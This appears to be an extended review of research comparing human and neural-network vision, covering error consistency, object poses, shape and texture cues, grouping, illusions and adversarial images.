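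Klein and colleagues started each round with the longest exposure and ended with the shortest. This order helped observers adapt, but tiredness may have lowered accuracy at the shortest exposures. Tiredness probably did not hide the peak, because observers completed four rounds and could rest between sets of pictures.

The results are good evidence that late reasoning or memory doesn't account for the whole difference between people and these networks, but they don't show exactly where in the visual system the difference begins. Klein and colleagues are also fairly confident that no other network trained for accuracy would reliably make more human-like errors. Ten image classifiers, all from 2021 or earlier and none of them a chat model, are a narrow basis for that conclusion.

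Design and training made little clear difference among the ten models. AlexNet, BagNet and Noisy Student had the lowest error consistency with people, which the paper attributes to their lack of robustness. Lack of robustness can't explain Noisy Student's result, because the same paper reports that noise and blur hardly reduced its accuracy. Noisy Student may instead have made too few mistakes to match people's, or made them on different pictures.

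### Ambiguous labels and familiar photographs

Some answers scored as errors in earlier experiments may not have been errors. A photograph of a dog in a boat has two defensible answers, but the scoring accepts only one. If the official label is "boat" and everyone answers "dog", the mistake in the label looks like an error that people share.

Klein and colleagues checked 3,259 intact photographs from the older experiments. Of these, 788 had been misclassified by at least one person, and at least 74 of those 788, or 9%, had ambiguous labels. When the team removed the problem images from the 2021 data, average EC between people fell only from 0.43 to 0.40 (±0.09 for each). Bad labels therefore explain little of the agreement between people in that study.

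For their own experiment, they inspected about 8,000 photographs by hand and kept roughly 900 in each category. People and networks made few mistakes on intact pictures from this cleaner set, which made EC unstable. If two observers are both right on 96 pictures, both wrong on one, and each wrong alone on one more, their EC is 0.49. Adding a single picture that they both get wrong raises it to 0.66. Noise and blur produced enough errors to avoid this instability, but the results then apply only to degraded pictures.

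The photographs came from the part of ImageNet on which many of the networks had trained, so those networks may have learned the right labels for particular photographs without learning a rule that works on new ones. To measure the effect, the team compared the networks with one another on training photographs and on ImageNet's separate validation photographs.

| Photographs | Average EC between networks, intact | ResNet-50 and CLIP transformer, intact |
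|---|---|---|
| Training set | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Validation set | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Both sets contained over 1,000 photographs, so small samples are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.67. Once the team added noise or blur, average EC was the same for both sets, and the values for individual pairs of networks were almost perfectly correlated. The main findings come from noisy and blurred photographs, so the difference probably doesn't affect them. Researchers who test networks on intact photographs should use validation images, because the source of the pictures can completely change which networks appear to agree.

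### Objects in unusual poses

People recognise an ordinary view of an elephant almost at once, but they take longer to recognise an object in an odd position. Abbas and Deny (2022) note in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* that the time people need grows steadily with an object's angle from upright. A feed-forward network, which passes signals through its layers in one direction, spends the same time on every picture.

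Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), whose paper later became *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested how well people recognise objects when viewing time is limited. They used computer models of 51 kinds of object to make 147 pictures without backgrounds, 51 upright and 96 rotated. Twelve people saw the pictures for 40 ms and another twelve for 150 ms. A flickering mask followed each picture for half a second, and then the participants chose between two names for the object. Afterwards, the participants saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took about two seconds to answer.

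| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Rotation had no measurable effect on people who had unlimited time, but it lowered the classifiers' accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. The artificial look of the pictures didn't cause this drop, because the same classifiers were right on 91% to 100% of pictures when the objects were tilted by only 10 degrees.

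At 40 ms, people and classifiers had almost the same accuracy on rotated objects, but their errors still differed. Ollikka and colleagues had chosen the pictures so that another network, Noisy Student, recognised roughly half of the poses and got the rest wrong. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the poses Noisy Student recognised and 54.2% on the others, whereas people did about equally well on both. EC was also significantly higher between classifiers than between classifiers and people.

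Choosing pictures this way favours agreement between networks, because it adds a difference in difficulty that only networks experience. The effect on EC should be small, though. With accuracies of 80.0% and 54.2%, two classifiers whose errors were otherwise unrelated would have an EC of about 0.08. The small number of pictures is a bigger weakness, because with 96 rotated pictures an individual EC could easily be off by 0.2. Each person also saw only a third of the pictures, so Ollikka and colleagues combined three people's answers into one complete "observer", which may have hidden some consistent human errors.

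The mistakes suggest what the classifiers and people relied on. The classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its thin legs look like matches, but most people saw from the overall structure that it couldn't be one. People who had 40 ms often mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar outline. The classifiers may have told the two apart by the pattern on the jellyfish's body. These are interpretations of selected examples, and the experiment didn't vary structure and surface detail separately.

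The result also qualifies the claim that networks had caught up with people on distorted photographs by 2021. In those experiments people saw each image for 200 ms before a mask appeared, and an extra second or two might have helped them. Extra time wouldn't always be enough, since the best models beat people on most LAION-C distortions even when people had 2.5 seconds.

The chat models varied far more than the classifiers. Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people given unlimited time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than people who saw the picture for 40 ms. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a chat model, like a person, can reconsider the picture in light of the two possible names. Gemini may also have trained on different data. All of these models date from 2024 and have since had successors, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Gemini's high score also doesn't show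 that it recognises objects as people do, because it made only two or three errors in a hundred, which leaves little to compare with people's errors.

### Matching shapes from different viewpoints

Naming an object depends on knowing what such objects usually look like. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used a task that requires no names. Each trial showed two pictures of one object from different angles and one picture of a different object. Observers had to pick the odd one out or, in some versions, match a sample picture to another view of the same object. The objects ranged from chairs and aeroplanes to invented shapes that nobody had seen before.

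More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials on over 2,000 sets of pictures. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, people scored 78%. The best model, a large version of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, scored 44%. CLIP models scored between 23% and 33%. Models that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures did no better than guessing.

Bonnen and colleagues gave the models some help. For each set of pictures, they trained a simple classifier on the model's encodings of similar sets to tell "same" from "different", while people had only a few practice trials. The largest DINOv2 had about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest one tested, but scored only 11 points higher.

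People and models tended to find the same sets hard, but the link was modest. Across individual sets, human accuracy correlated with DINOv2's at 0.35, while the average scores of two random halves of the human group correlated at 0.93. DINOv2 therefore captured only a small part of a very stable human pattern. Because the analysis averages accuracy over many people, it can't show whether the model would match any one person's mistakes.

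People also spent longer on the sets where the model was less accurate (reaction time and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.29). Different people looked at similar parts of each object, but DINOv2's internal attention predicted those parts no better than chance. Bonnen and colleagues conclude that people do better partly because they spend more time on hard pictures and collect information over several glances.

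This experiment measured how long people took but didn't restrict their viewing time, so it can't show by itself that looking longer made them more accurate. For causal evidence, Bonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who saw the pictures for less than 100 ms did about as well as vision models. People with damage to brain areas that combine successive glances also performed at about the models' level, even without a strict time limit.

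During the extra time, the brain may gather more evidence from a noisy signal or send signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones. This feedback seems to begin after about 80 ms. Eye movements and exchanges with other parts of the brain could also help, but they take at least 150 ms. In the pose experiment, people improved by almost 19 points between 40 and 150 ms, too early for eye movements to explain much of the gain. They gained another ten points with unlimited viewing, when eye movements could have helped.

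Looking repeatedly is still hard for chat models, as their low scores on the ActiveVision puzzles in July 2026 showed. Zhang and colleagues didn't limit people's viewing time, so their data don't show whether hurried people would fail the same puzzles.

### Size, clutter and the edge of vision

When people see a scene only briefly, they are less accurate at detecting small objects than large ones. In *Ultra-rapid object categorization in real-world scenes with top-down manipulations*, Xu, Kankanhalli and Zhao (2019) showed 33 people grey photographs of everyday scenes for 20 ms each and asked whether each contained a target such as an animal or a vehicle. A mask followed after a gap of up to 110 ms. People were right 94.6% of the time for the largest targets and 86.0% for the smallest, which covered no more than about 0.14% of the picture. Guessing would have been right half the time.

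People can also miss a large object if it is the wrong size for its surroundings, such as a toothbrush as long as the bathroom counter. Klein and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Eckstein and others in which people often missed giant objects in scenes, while neural networks found them. People probably search for an object at the size they expect it to be, which saves effort in ordinary scenes. A human-like model ought to make the same mistake, but an accuracy benchmark would reward a model for avoiding it.

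Away from the centre of gaze, vision is limited by *crowding* as well as blur. Crowding is the interference of nearby objects with one another, so a letter that is readable alone at the edge of vision may become unreadable between two others. *COCO-Periph* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2024) imitates this loss of information by transforming photographs with a model of peripheral vision. Networks detected objects in the transformed photographs less well than people did in their peripheral vision. Training on such photographs narrowed the gap, but the networks still didn't respond to clutter as people do. *Human-Like Attention?* found that chat models also lack people's advantage near the centre of the screen.

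People make a different kind of error when many objects are in view, because they have to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. Someone who glimpses a red square and a green circle may report a red circle. Psychologists call this the *binding problem*. Campbell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem* that it explains why chat models that describe complicated scenes well can fail at counting or at finding one object among many. The models made more errors as the number of objects grew, much as people do when they have no time to examine the objects one by one.

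Hurried people and chat models show a similar overall trend, but that doesn't show that they confuse the same objects. Counting was still the hardest ability for the models in *HumanSightBench* in 2026, but people had up to a minute per question. If binding is the cause, the models' errors should look more like those of people given a fraction of a second than those of people given a minute. Testing this would require showing the same crowded pictures to the models and to hurried people, and recording each wrong answer.

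### Three ways to limit the model

Researchers who want to compare a model with hurried or peripheral human vision have three main options.

| Approach | What the experimenter does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Compares the model's usual answers with people's answers at each exposure | Unequal viewing conditions may explain a difference |
| Filtered input | Passes pictures through a simulation of the eye or of peripheral vision | The result depends on the simulation |
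| Capped computation | Allows the model fewer steps or less reasoning | Nobody knows how many steps correspond to 50 ms |

Leaving the model unrestricted is the simplest choice, and it suited Klein and colleagues, who wanted to know whether people become more like an ordinary network at some exposure. To test this, they had to keep the network the same throughout. They considered producing more errors by adding random noise inside the networks instead of degrading the pictures, but rejected the idea because a network with noise in its deeper layers is arguably a different model.

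A filter is more useful when the difference between people and networks might begin in the eye. If a network that receives human-like input starts to make human-like errors, its earlier errors probably came from detail that people can't see. If the difference remains, later processing is the more likely cause. Firestone describes networks that became more robust to distortion when researchers gave them a human-like fovea (the small central area of sharp vision) or a first layer modelled on the visual cortex. In another experiment, adversarial images designed to fool networks with a simulated retina also fooled people who saw them briefly.

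These results are encouraging, but greater robustness doesn't mean that a network fails on the same pictures as people. To apply a filter for peripheral vision, the experimenter also needs to know where the person is looking. This is easy with a brief central display, because the eyes have no time to move. With longer viewing, the experimenter has to record each eye movement and give the model a matching series of views.

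A mask interrupts processing after the eye has taken in the picture, so filtering a network's input cannot fully imitate it. Limiting the network's computation comes closer. This is hard to do with an ordinary classifier, which passes each picture once through a fixed series of layers, but a recurrent network, which feeds its results back into earlier layers, can be stopped after fewer cycles. Ollikka and colleagues think such feedback might help networks recognise unusual poses, but knew of no attempt to test this.

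Chat models offer a more practical test because developers let users choose how much reasoning a model does. An experimenter could check whether a model's errors at low effort resemble those of people who see a picture for 40 ms, and whether its errors at high effort resemble those of people with unlimited time. The setting controls how much text the model produces while reasoning, but may have little effect on how it first encodes the picture. A model that initially misreads the picture could reason for longer and still give the same wrong answer.

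## Experiments that isolate shape, grouping and illusions

A person and a network may both mistake a blurred bear for a dog, but for different reasons. An experimenter can tell those reasons apart by changing the bear's outline and background separately. In 2026, experiments of this kind found that most networks still used an object's overall shape less than people do, and that none showed more than a trace of a motion illusion that people see. But some networks with different training reproduced human abilities or illusions, so other networks may not share one network's failure.

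### Changing one cue at a time

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a cue that might matter for recognition, such as the outline.
2. Make two versions of each picture that differ in this cue and in as little else as possible.
3. Measure how people's answers change between the versions.
4. Check whether the model's answers change in the same way.

This test compares changes in performance, so a model can pass without being as accurate as people, and can fail by staying accurate when people do not. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, rearranged pieces of animal silhouettes, which preserved each piece of outline but disrupted the overall shape. These "Frankenstein" shapes confused people but not networks. An accuracy test would count this result in the networks' favour, even though it suggests that they made little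 use of how the parts fit together.

### The case against natural photographs

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues made the case for such experiments in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), published with commentaries by other researchers. They dispute the view that deep neural networks are the best available models of human vision. Many scientists hold this view, largely because networks are better than other models at classifying photographs, predicting people's errors and predicting brain activity. The criticism also applies to error consistency (EC), since a high EC is evidence that a network predicts people's errors.

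Largely the same team explained the reasoning in a later paper, *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024). In an ordinary photograph, several cues indicate the same answer. A zebra has a zebra's outline and a zebra's stripes, so a network that uses only texture can predict the responses of a brain that uses shape. Errors can match in the same way, as with the blurred bear. Biscione and colleagues cite a finding that Brain-Score's predictions for two areas of the visual cortex depended largely on the pictures' backgrounds rather than the objects.

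Later brain recordings support part of this argument. According to Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente* (2026), Muzellec and Kar recorded activity at 288 sites in the brains of two macaques. Networks predicted this activity fairly well, but the activity did not explain many of the networks' internal features. Each monkey's activity, however, predicted the other's. The networks therefore seem to use information that has no counterpart in the recorded activity, although unrecorded neurons might carry some of it.

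### What the commentators replied

Several commentators accept that networks fail these tests but disagree about what to do next. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, want to keep deep learning and give it tasks closer to those vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled movements. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, say that as networks get larger and more accurate, their strategies are becoming less like people's. Slagter (2023) argues that human perception is an active, top-down process, while developers typically train networks by feeding them images.

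Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe neural networks as a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. On this view, a network that fails an experiment is evidence against that network, not against all networks.

In the sharpest reply, a group that included Martin Schrimpf, a developer of Brain-Score, objected that Bowers and colleagues had offered no better model and had avoided the public benchmarks on which researchers could compare models.

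In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues agreed that networks will play an important role in modelling human vision, but argued that scientists should build models to explain vision rather than to predict data. They also rejected the demand that every serious model be able to process actual images, which would exclude many psychological theories.

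Much of the dispute is about which kind of success a model should achieve first. In a later exchange on the blog infinitefaculty, the blogger argued that explanations need to be grounded in models that can do the full range of natural tasks. A researcher who co-wrote the 2023 article replied that most researchers are trying to understand particular properties of the mind, and that a network offered as a model of humans has to behave like them in experiments on those properties.

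Bowers and colleagues are right that natural photographs alone can't show which cue a network uses, but public benchmarks can also include controlled experiments. Brain-Score has since added three experiments from the MindSet collection, and model-vs-human already contained silhouettes and shape-and-texture pictures.

### The MindSet tests

MindSet: Vision packages 30 psychological experiments so that researchers can run them on networks. Its software can also generate new versions with different sizes, colours or numbers of pictures. Examples include:

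| Test | Pictures | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Weber's law | Lines of different lengths | Tell 2 cm from 4 cm as easily as 1 cm from 2 cm |
| Müller-Lyer illusion | Equal lines with arrow-like ends | Judge the lines to be unequal |
| Ebbinghaus illusion | A circle surrounded by other circles | Misjudge its size, depending on the circles around it |
| Thatcher effect | Faces with the eyes or mouth turned over | Notice the change less when the whole face is upside down |
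| Uncrowding | A target surrounded by other shapes | Sometimes identify it better when more shapes are added |
| Global modification | Objects with the top part flipped left to right | Recognise them much less often |

An image classifier can't say how large a circle looks, so the experimenter has to work this out from its internal responses. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, the procedure is:

1. Scramble the display, so that the same circles no longer produce the illusion.
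2. Train a small program, called a decoder, to estimate the size of the target circle from the network's responses to scrambled displays.
3. Apply the decoder to the network's responses to the real illusion.
4. Check whether the estimates are wrong in the same direction as people's.

The direction matters, since a decoder might make errors simply because the new arrangement is unfamiliar. Biscione and colleagues tried nine of the experiments on 15 networks but present this as a demonstration rather than a strong test of those networks.

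Chat models can answer questions about size directly, but an experimenter first needs to test whether a model can compare two plain lines. If it can't, its answers can't show that it resists the Müller-Lyer illusion. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) combined 22 MindSet tests with clinical tests of vision. In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), researchers who gave clinical tests to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini report that the models were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing line lengths.

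### Shape against texture

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind, which uses pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly named the shape, while CNNs trained on ImageNet often named the texture. The usual score, shape bias, is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers.

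This score ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose a model sees 100 such pictures and names the shape in 60, the texture in 20 and something else in 20. Its shape bias is 60 out of 80, or 75%. A model that names the shape in 8, the texture in 2 and something else in 90 has a higher shape bias, 80%, although it names the shape or texture in only 10 pictures.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) also objects to forcing a choice between shape and texture, since good vision should use both. Its test uses pairs of pictures made from the same small patches, arranged to show a different object in each. A model has to use the arrangement to name both objects, because local texture can't distinguish them.

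In September 2026, Kato, He and colleagues at New York University published a much larger test in the journal *iScience*. They compared people with more than 200 networks, using 240 images from 48 everyday categories. As the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the pictures included:

- solid black silhouettes, which keep only the overall shape;
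- textures such as fur, without an outline;
- many small objects packed together, which keep the inner detail but destroy the usual outline.

No network matched the human pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks were consistently worse than people on silhouettes. Networks trained on images with text had more human-like accuracy overall, but lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

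In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematode worms.

These answers are strong evidence that the crosses dominated the networks' responses, but weaker evidence that the networks had no information about the outline. All four labels are among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, several of which describe repeated patterns. A network has to give one answer, and a crossword is a reasonable description of a picture full of crosses. Limiting the networks to the 48 everyday categories would show whether they could use the outline when the pattern labels were unavailable. The agency's report gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the gap is unknown from it.

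Flat outlines may exaggerate the difference between people and networks. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, used computer models of objects with substituted textures and added the shading and inner lines that convey depth. People still named the shape better than all three networks tested, but the depth cues narrowed the gap.

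Training can make a larger difference. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* that networks trained on sequences of views and information about the viewer's movement matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape. The best model in Bonnen's similar 2024 experiment had been far behind people, and the new result shows that this gap was not a permanent limit of neural networks.

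### Grouping parts into wholes

To recognise a shape from fragments, an observer has to work out which fragments belong together as a whole, or *Gestalt*. In one standard test, the observer looks for a path of aligned stripes among randomly tilted ones. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (2025), by Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, used displays of 256 small striped patches. In half of the displays, 12 of the patches formed a path. AlexNet's responses contained enough information to detect the path, although the network has no feedback connections.

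In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on fragmented pictures from 12 everyday categories. Some fragments were short lines that showed the direction of the outline, while others were dots that did not. Networks trained on more images gained more from the lines than from the dots, which suggests that networks can learn this kind of grouping from large amounts of data.

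*More Accurate, Less Human* tested 45 models on four grouping tasks, using human data from earlier studies. Fifteen were image encoders, which convert a picture into a list of numbers, and 30 were chat models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The silhouette task was the only one on which the researchers could compare both accuracy and EC. Ten people had averaged about 72% on it. 34 of the 45 models did better, but only four of them reached the average EC between people.

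Higher accuracy can make a model less human-like. Suppose people's most common answer is right on 64 of 80 silhouettes and wrong on the other 16. Model A gets all 80 right, so it matches people's most common answer on 64. Model B gets the same 64 right as people and gives their wrong answer on 12 of the other 16, so it matches on 76.

| | Accuracy | Agreement with people's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
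| Model A | 100% | 80% |
| Model B | 80% | 95% |

Model A is more accurate only because it succeeds where people usually fail, and each of these successes lowers its agreement with them.

Even so, the paper's title overstates its result. Across the 45 models, accuracy and EC had a weak positive correlation (0.38), so more accurate models tended to be slightly more human-like. The four models that reached the human level of EC were also more accurate than people. Accuracy also limits EC, contrary to the paper's claim that it leaves EC free to vary. If a model is right on 95% of the silhouettes and a person is right on 72%, their EC can't be above about 0.24, which is half the human average.

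Differences between the tests may explain why the high accuracy on silhouettes seems to contradict the results of Kato, He and colleagues. The Gestalt study offered only 16 categories, the people it used for comparison had seen each picture briefly, and a simple classifier fitted to 80 other silhouettes helped the encoders. Many of its best results also came from recent chat models. Together, the studies suggest that models can identify silhouettes when the task helps them, but that most image networks use overall shape less readily than people do.

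Models also ranked differently from task to task. DINOv2 was the best encoder at grouping colours but only average at grouping objects, while CLIP was the best at grouping objects but unremarkable with colours. Rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62, so a good score on one task does not reliably predict a good score on another.

The fourth task was to count the colours in a scatterplot. People can separate only about 6 to 12 groups by colour, so a model with the same limit should become less accurate around that number. None of the model families showed this pattern. This result is tentative because the test used only 40 plots and had no individual human answers for comparison.

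### A motion illusion

After people watch something move in one direction, a still object can seem shifted slightly the other way. This is one form of the *motion aftereffect*. Experimenters can use it to change where an object appears to be without changing the picture.

Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, had 22 people watch stripes drift left or right, first for 30 seconds and later for three seconds at a time. After each exposure, an object appeared for 100 ms and participants clicked where they had seen its centre. Their clicks were on average 0.20 degrees further left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees further right after leftward motion. One degree is roughly the width of a fingertip at arm's length. The clicks did not shift reliably up or down.

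The team also recorded activity in macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. They trained a decoder to estimate an object's position from this activity, then applied it to activity recorded after the monkeys had watched moving stripes. The table shows the difference between the positions estimated after leftward and rightward motion. A positive number means the shift was in the same direction as in humans.

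| Observer | Difference in degrees |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33 |
| Macaque IT cortex | 0.84 |
| SlowFast (video network) | 0.019 |
| ConvRNN (video network with feedback) | −0.002 |
| Five image networks with simulated fatigue | −0.0002 to 0.0018 |

The evidence from the monkeys is less clear when the total is split by direction of motion. The shift was large after rightward motion, at 0.71 degrees, but only 0.14 degrees after leftward motion, which could easily be due to chance. The monkeys only watched the pictures and did not report what they saw, so the study compares their brain activity with people's reports.

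An ordinary image network was bound to fail because it processes each picture independently of earlier ones. The researchers therefore made the units in five image networks respond less and less to continued motion, at rates measured in the monkeys' neurons. This made the networks' position estimates less consistent but did not shift them in the direction that human estimates shift.

SlowFast and ConvRNN are a fairer test because they process sequences of images. SlowFast's shift was only about 6% as large as people's, but it was in the same direction and consistent enough across the 40 pictures that it probably wasn't due to chance. An earlier conference abstract from the same laboratory, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models*, also names SlowFast in its title as showing the bias. The effect in this network is therefore more accurately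 described as tiny than absent.

The researchers produced a larger shift by transforming three networks' responses the way motion had changed the monkeys' neurons. But the neural data used to build this transformation already contained the shift, so the result shows that these networks can represent the illusion without showing that they would develop it themselves.

The preprint's adaptation tests involved seven networks. Nautilus reports that the study included 79 people, two macaques and nine networks in total. It also notes that nobody has shown that adding the illusion would make a vision system work better. By ordinary standards, the networks did better than people because they kept locating the object correctly.

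### When no answer is correct

Unlike the motion experiment, which has a correct answer that people miss, some tests have no correct answer. These can show how an observer extends what it has learned to a new kind of input. For example, neither outline nor texture is a wrong way to classify the cat with an elephant's skin, so an observer's answer shows which one it has learned to use.

The odd-one-out tasks in *More Accurate, Less Human* work similarly. Three photographs don't determine which object is least like the other two, so the researchers used the most common human choice as the answer. The lower reference point for a model's score is 39%, the share of human choices that always choosing the same position would match. The upper one is 86.3%, the share of repeated tests on which people's own most common choice stayed the same. CLIP, the best encoder, matched 49.8%, less than a quarter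 of the way from the lower figure to the upper one. Ten of the 23 closed chat models did better than CLIP.

Scoring against the most common choice hides disagreement between people. If six out of ten people answer "cat" and four answer "elephant", a model that always outputs "cat" matches the majority but gives no sign that the picture is ambiguous. When a model assigns probabilities to its answers, researchers can compare these with the proportions of people who gave each answer. A model that gives "cat" 60% and "elephant" 40% would match people better than one that gives 100% to either.

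### Few pictures, chosen effects and familiar illusions

These experiments often use few pictures. The motion study used 40, the Gestalt study used 80 to test silhouettes, and Kato and He used 240, an average of five per category. Testing many models doesn't compensate for this, because an odd set of pictures could affect all of them in the same way. Many of the experiments also compare only average effects, not individual answers.

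Researchers also choose which effects to test. Biscione and colleagues complain of a strong bias towards looking for similarities between networks and people, but critics of networks could assemble a collection with the opposite bias. Nobody has a complete list of human visual effects from which to draw a random sample, so even a fair count of how many of the 30 MindSet effects a model reproduces would not measure what share of human vision it captures.

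Chat models raise another problem because their training text probably includes descriptions of famous illusions. A model shown the Müller-Lyer figure might rely on those descriptions instead of comparing the lines, whether it answers that they are equal or that one looks longer. Making one line actually longer would help to detect this, because a model that still called the lines equal would probably be repeating its training text.

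Networks trained only on images avoid this problem, and some show illusions. Spider's Web's *Pokazali to złudzenie ludziom, małpom i sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) mentions earlier experiments at York University in which some networks showed brightness illusions similar to people's. Nautilus' *AI Can See Optical Illusions* (2026) describes a Japanese network that learned to predict the next frame in videos of natural landscapes. The researchers showed it Benham's top, a spinning black-and-white disc on which people see faint colours. The network's predicted images also contained faint colours, which changed as they do for people when the researchers moved the disc's arcs or reversed its direction.

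## Experiments with images generated from models

A computer can search for images on which a model should disagree with people, or with another model, without anyone guessing the reason in advance. By contrast, an experimenter who tests whether a network relies on outlines or textures must already suspect that those cues matter. Experiments with computer-generated images show that changes designed to fool networks also influence people, though far more weakly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) reports that even networks trained to resist those changes often disagree with people about images that people classify consistently.

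### Why ordinary photographs separate models poorly

If two classifiers each label 95% of a set of 1,000 photographs correctly, they must give the same answer on at least 900 of them. When people label the same set, only the photographs on which the models disagree, at most 100, can show which model's labels are closer to people's.

The more accurate model may also be relying on a shortcut. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Researchers can compute images that expose such differences in three main ways.

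| Type of image | What the computer looks for | What the experimenter tests |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial image | A small change that alters a model's answer | Whether people's answers shift the same way |
| Metamer | A different image that produces the same responses inside a model | Whether people still recognise the object |
| Controversial stimulus | An image on which two models disagree | Which model people agree with |

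### Adversarial images

To make a network classify a photograph of a cat as a dog, a computer typically does the following:

1. It calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the probability the network gives to "dog".
2. It changes all the pixels slightly in the directions that raise this probability.
3. It repeats these steps, without letting any pixel value move more than a fixed amount, called ε, from the original.

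Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 2 is a tiny change, while people can notice an ε of 32. Nobody can carry out the first step on a human brain. But a change computed for one network often fools others, especially if it is optimised against several at once, so it might also fool people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. They computed changes with an ε of 32 against ten CNNs, using a filter that imitated the eye's loss of detail away from the centre of gaze. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 ms, followed by masks, and people chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. There were four kinds of picture:

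- an unchanged photograph;
- a photograph altered towards the wrong label;
- a photograph with the same alteration turned upside down before the computer added it;
- a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, altered slightly more strongly towards one of the two labels.

The upside-down alteration adds the same amount of visual noise, but it changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the targeted alterations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

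People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the unchanged or upside-down versions. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the adversarial pictures than on the unchanged ones, and 22 did worse than on the upside-down ones. When neither label was correct, people in all three groups chose the targeted one more than half the time, so the alterations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

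The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that errors increased by between 4 and 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down versions. That figure comes from an experiment with exactly the same participant numbers as the 2018 study, so it is probably the same data rather than a replication.

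Elsayed and colleagues concluded that people with unlimited time were not fooled, perhaps because feedback in the brain protects them. The later paper casts some doubt on this, since about 50 people with no time limit misclassified 13.5% of adversarial images of cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% of the controls. However, such large changes to the images may simply hide details that people need to tell the animals apart.

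Veerabadran and colleagues therefore used smaller changes, with ε between 2 and 16, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 people compared two versions of the same photograph. For example, a computer might alter a photograph of an omelette towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other, and the person would say which looked more like a cat. The omelette itself gives no reason to prefer either version, so even a weak influence from the changes can show up in the answers.

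At an ε of 2, people chose the version predicted by the networks on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that was not used to compute the changes chose it on 85.3%. People averaged roughly 56% across all four strengths of alteration. They still made few errors when asked to classify the altered pictures. The result is good evidence that people and networks share a sensitivity to these changes, but it is much weaker in people.

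### Can people see what fools a network?

*Fooling images* are adversarial images that don't start from a photograph. They are patterns that look meaningless to most people, but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. For example, a network might call a golden blob a bagel.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had named such pictures and asked them to guess its answers. In the first of eight experiments, people saw each of 48 pictures with the network's label and a label taken at random from the other pictures, and they chose the network's label 74% of the time. In another, they saw all 48 labels at once, and Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of people chose the network's label more often than chance. The figure was 90% when the instructions didn't mention a machine and just asked what the picture was.

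Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that these percentages measure how many participants agreed with the network, not how often they agreed. Anyone who matched the network on at least two of the 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it once. By this method, about 45% of participants would count as agreeing even if they all guessed at random. People matched the network on about 10% of pictures, well above the 2% expected from guessing, but none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of the pictures.

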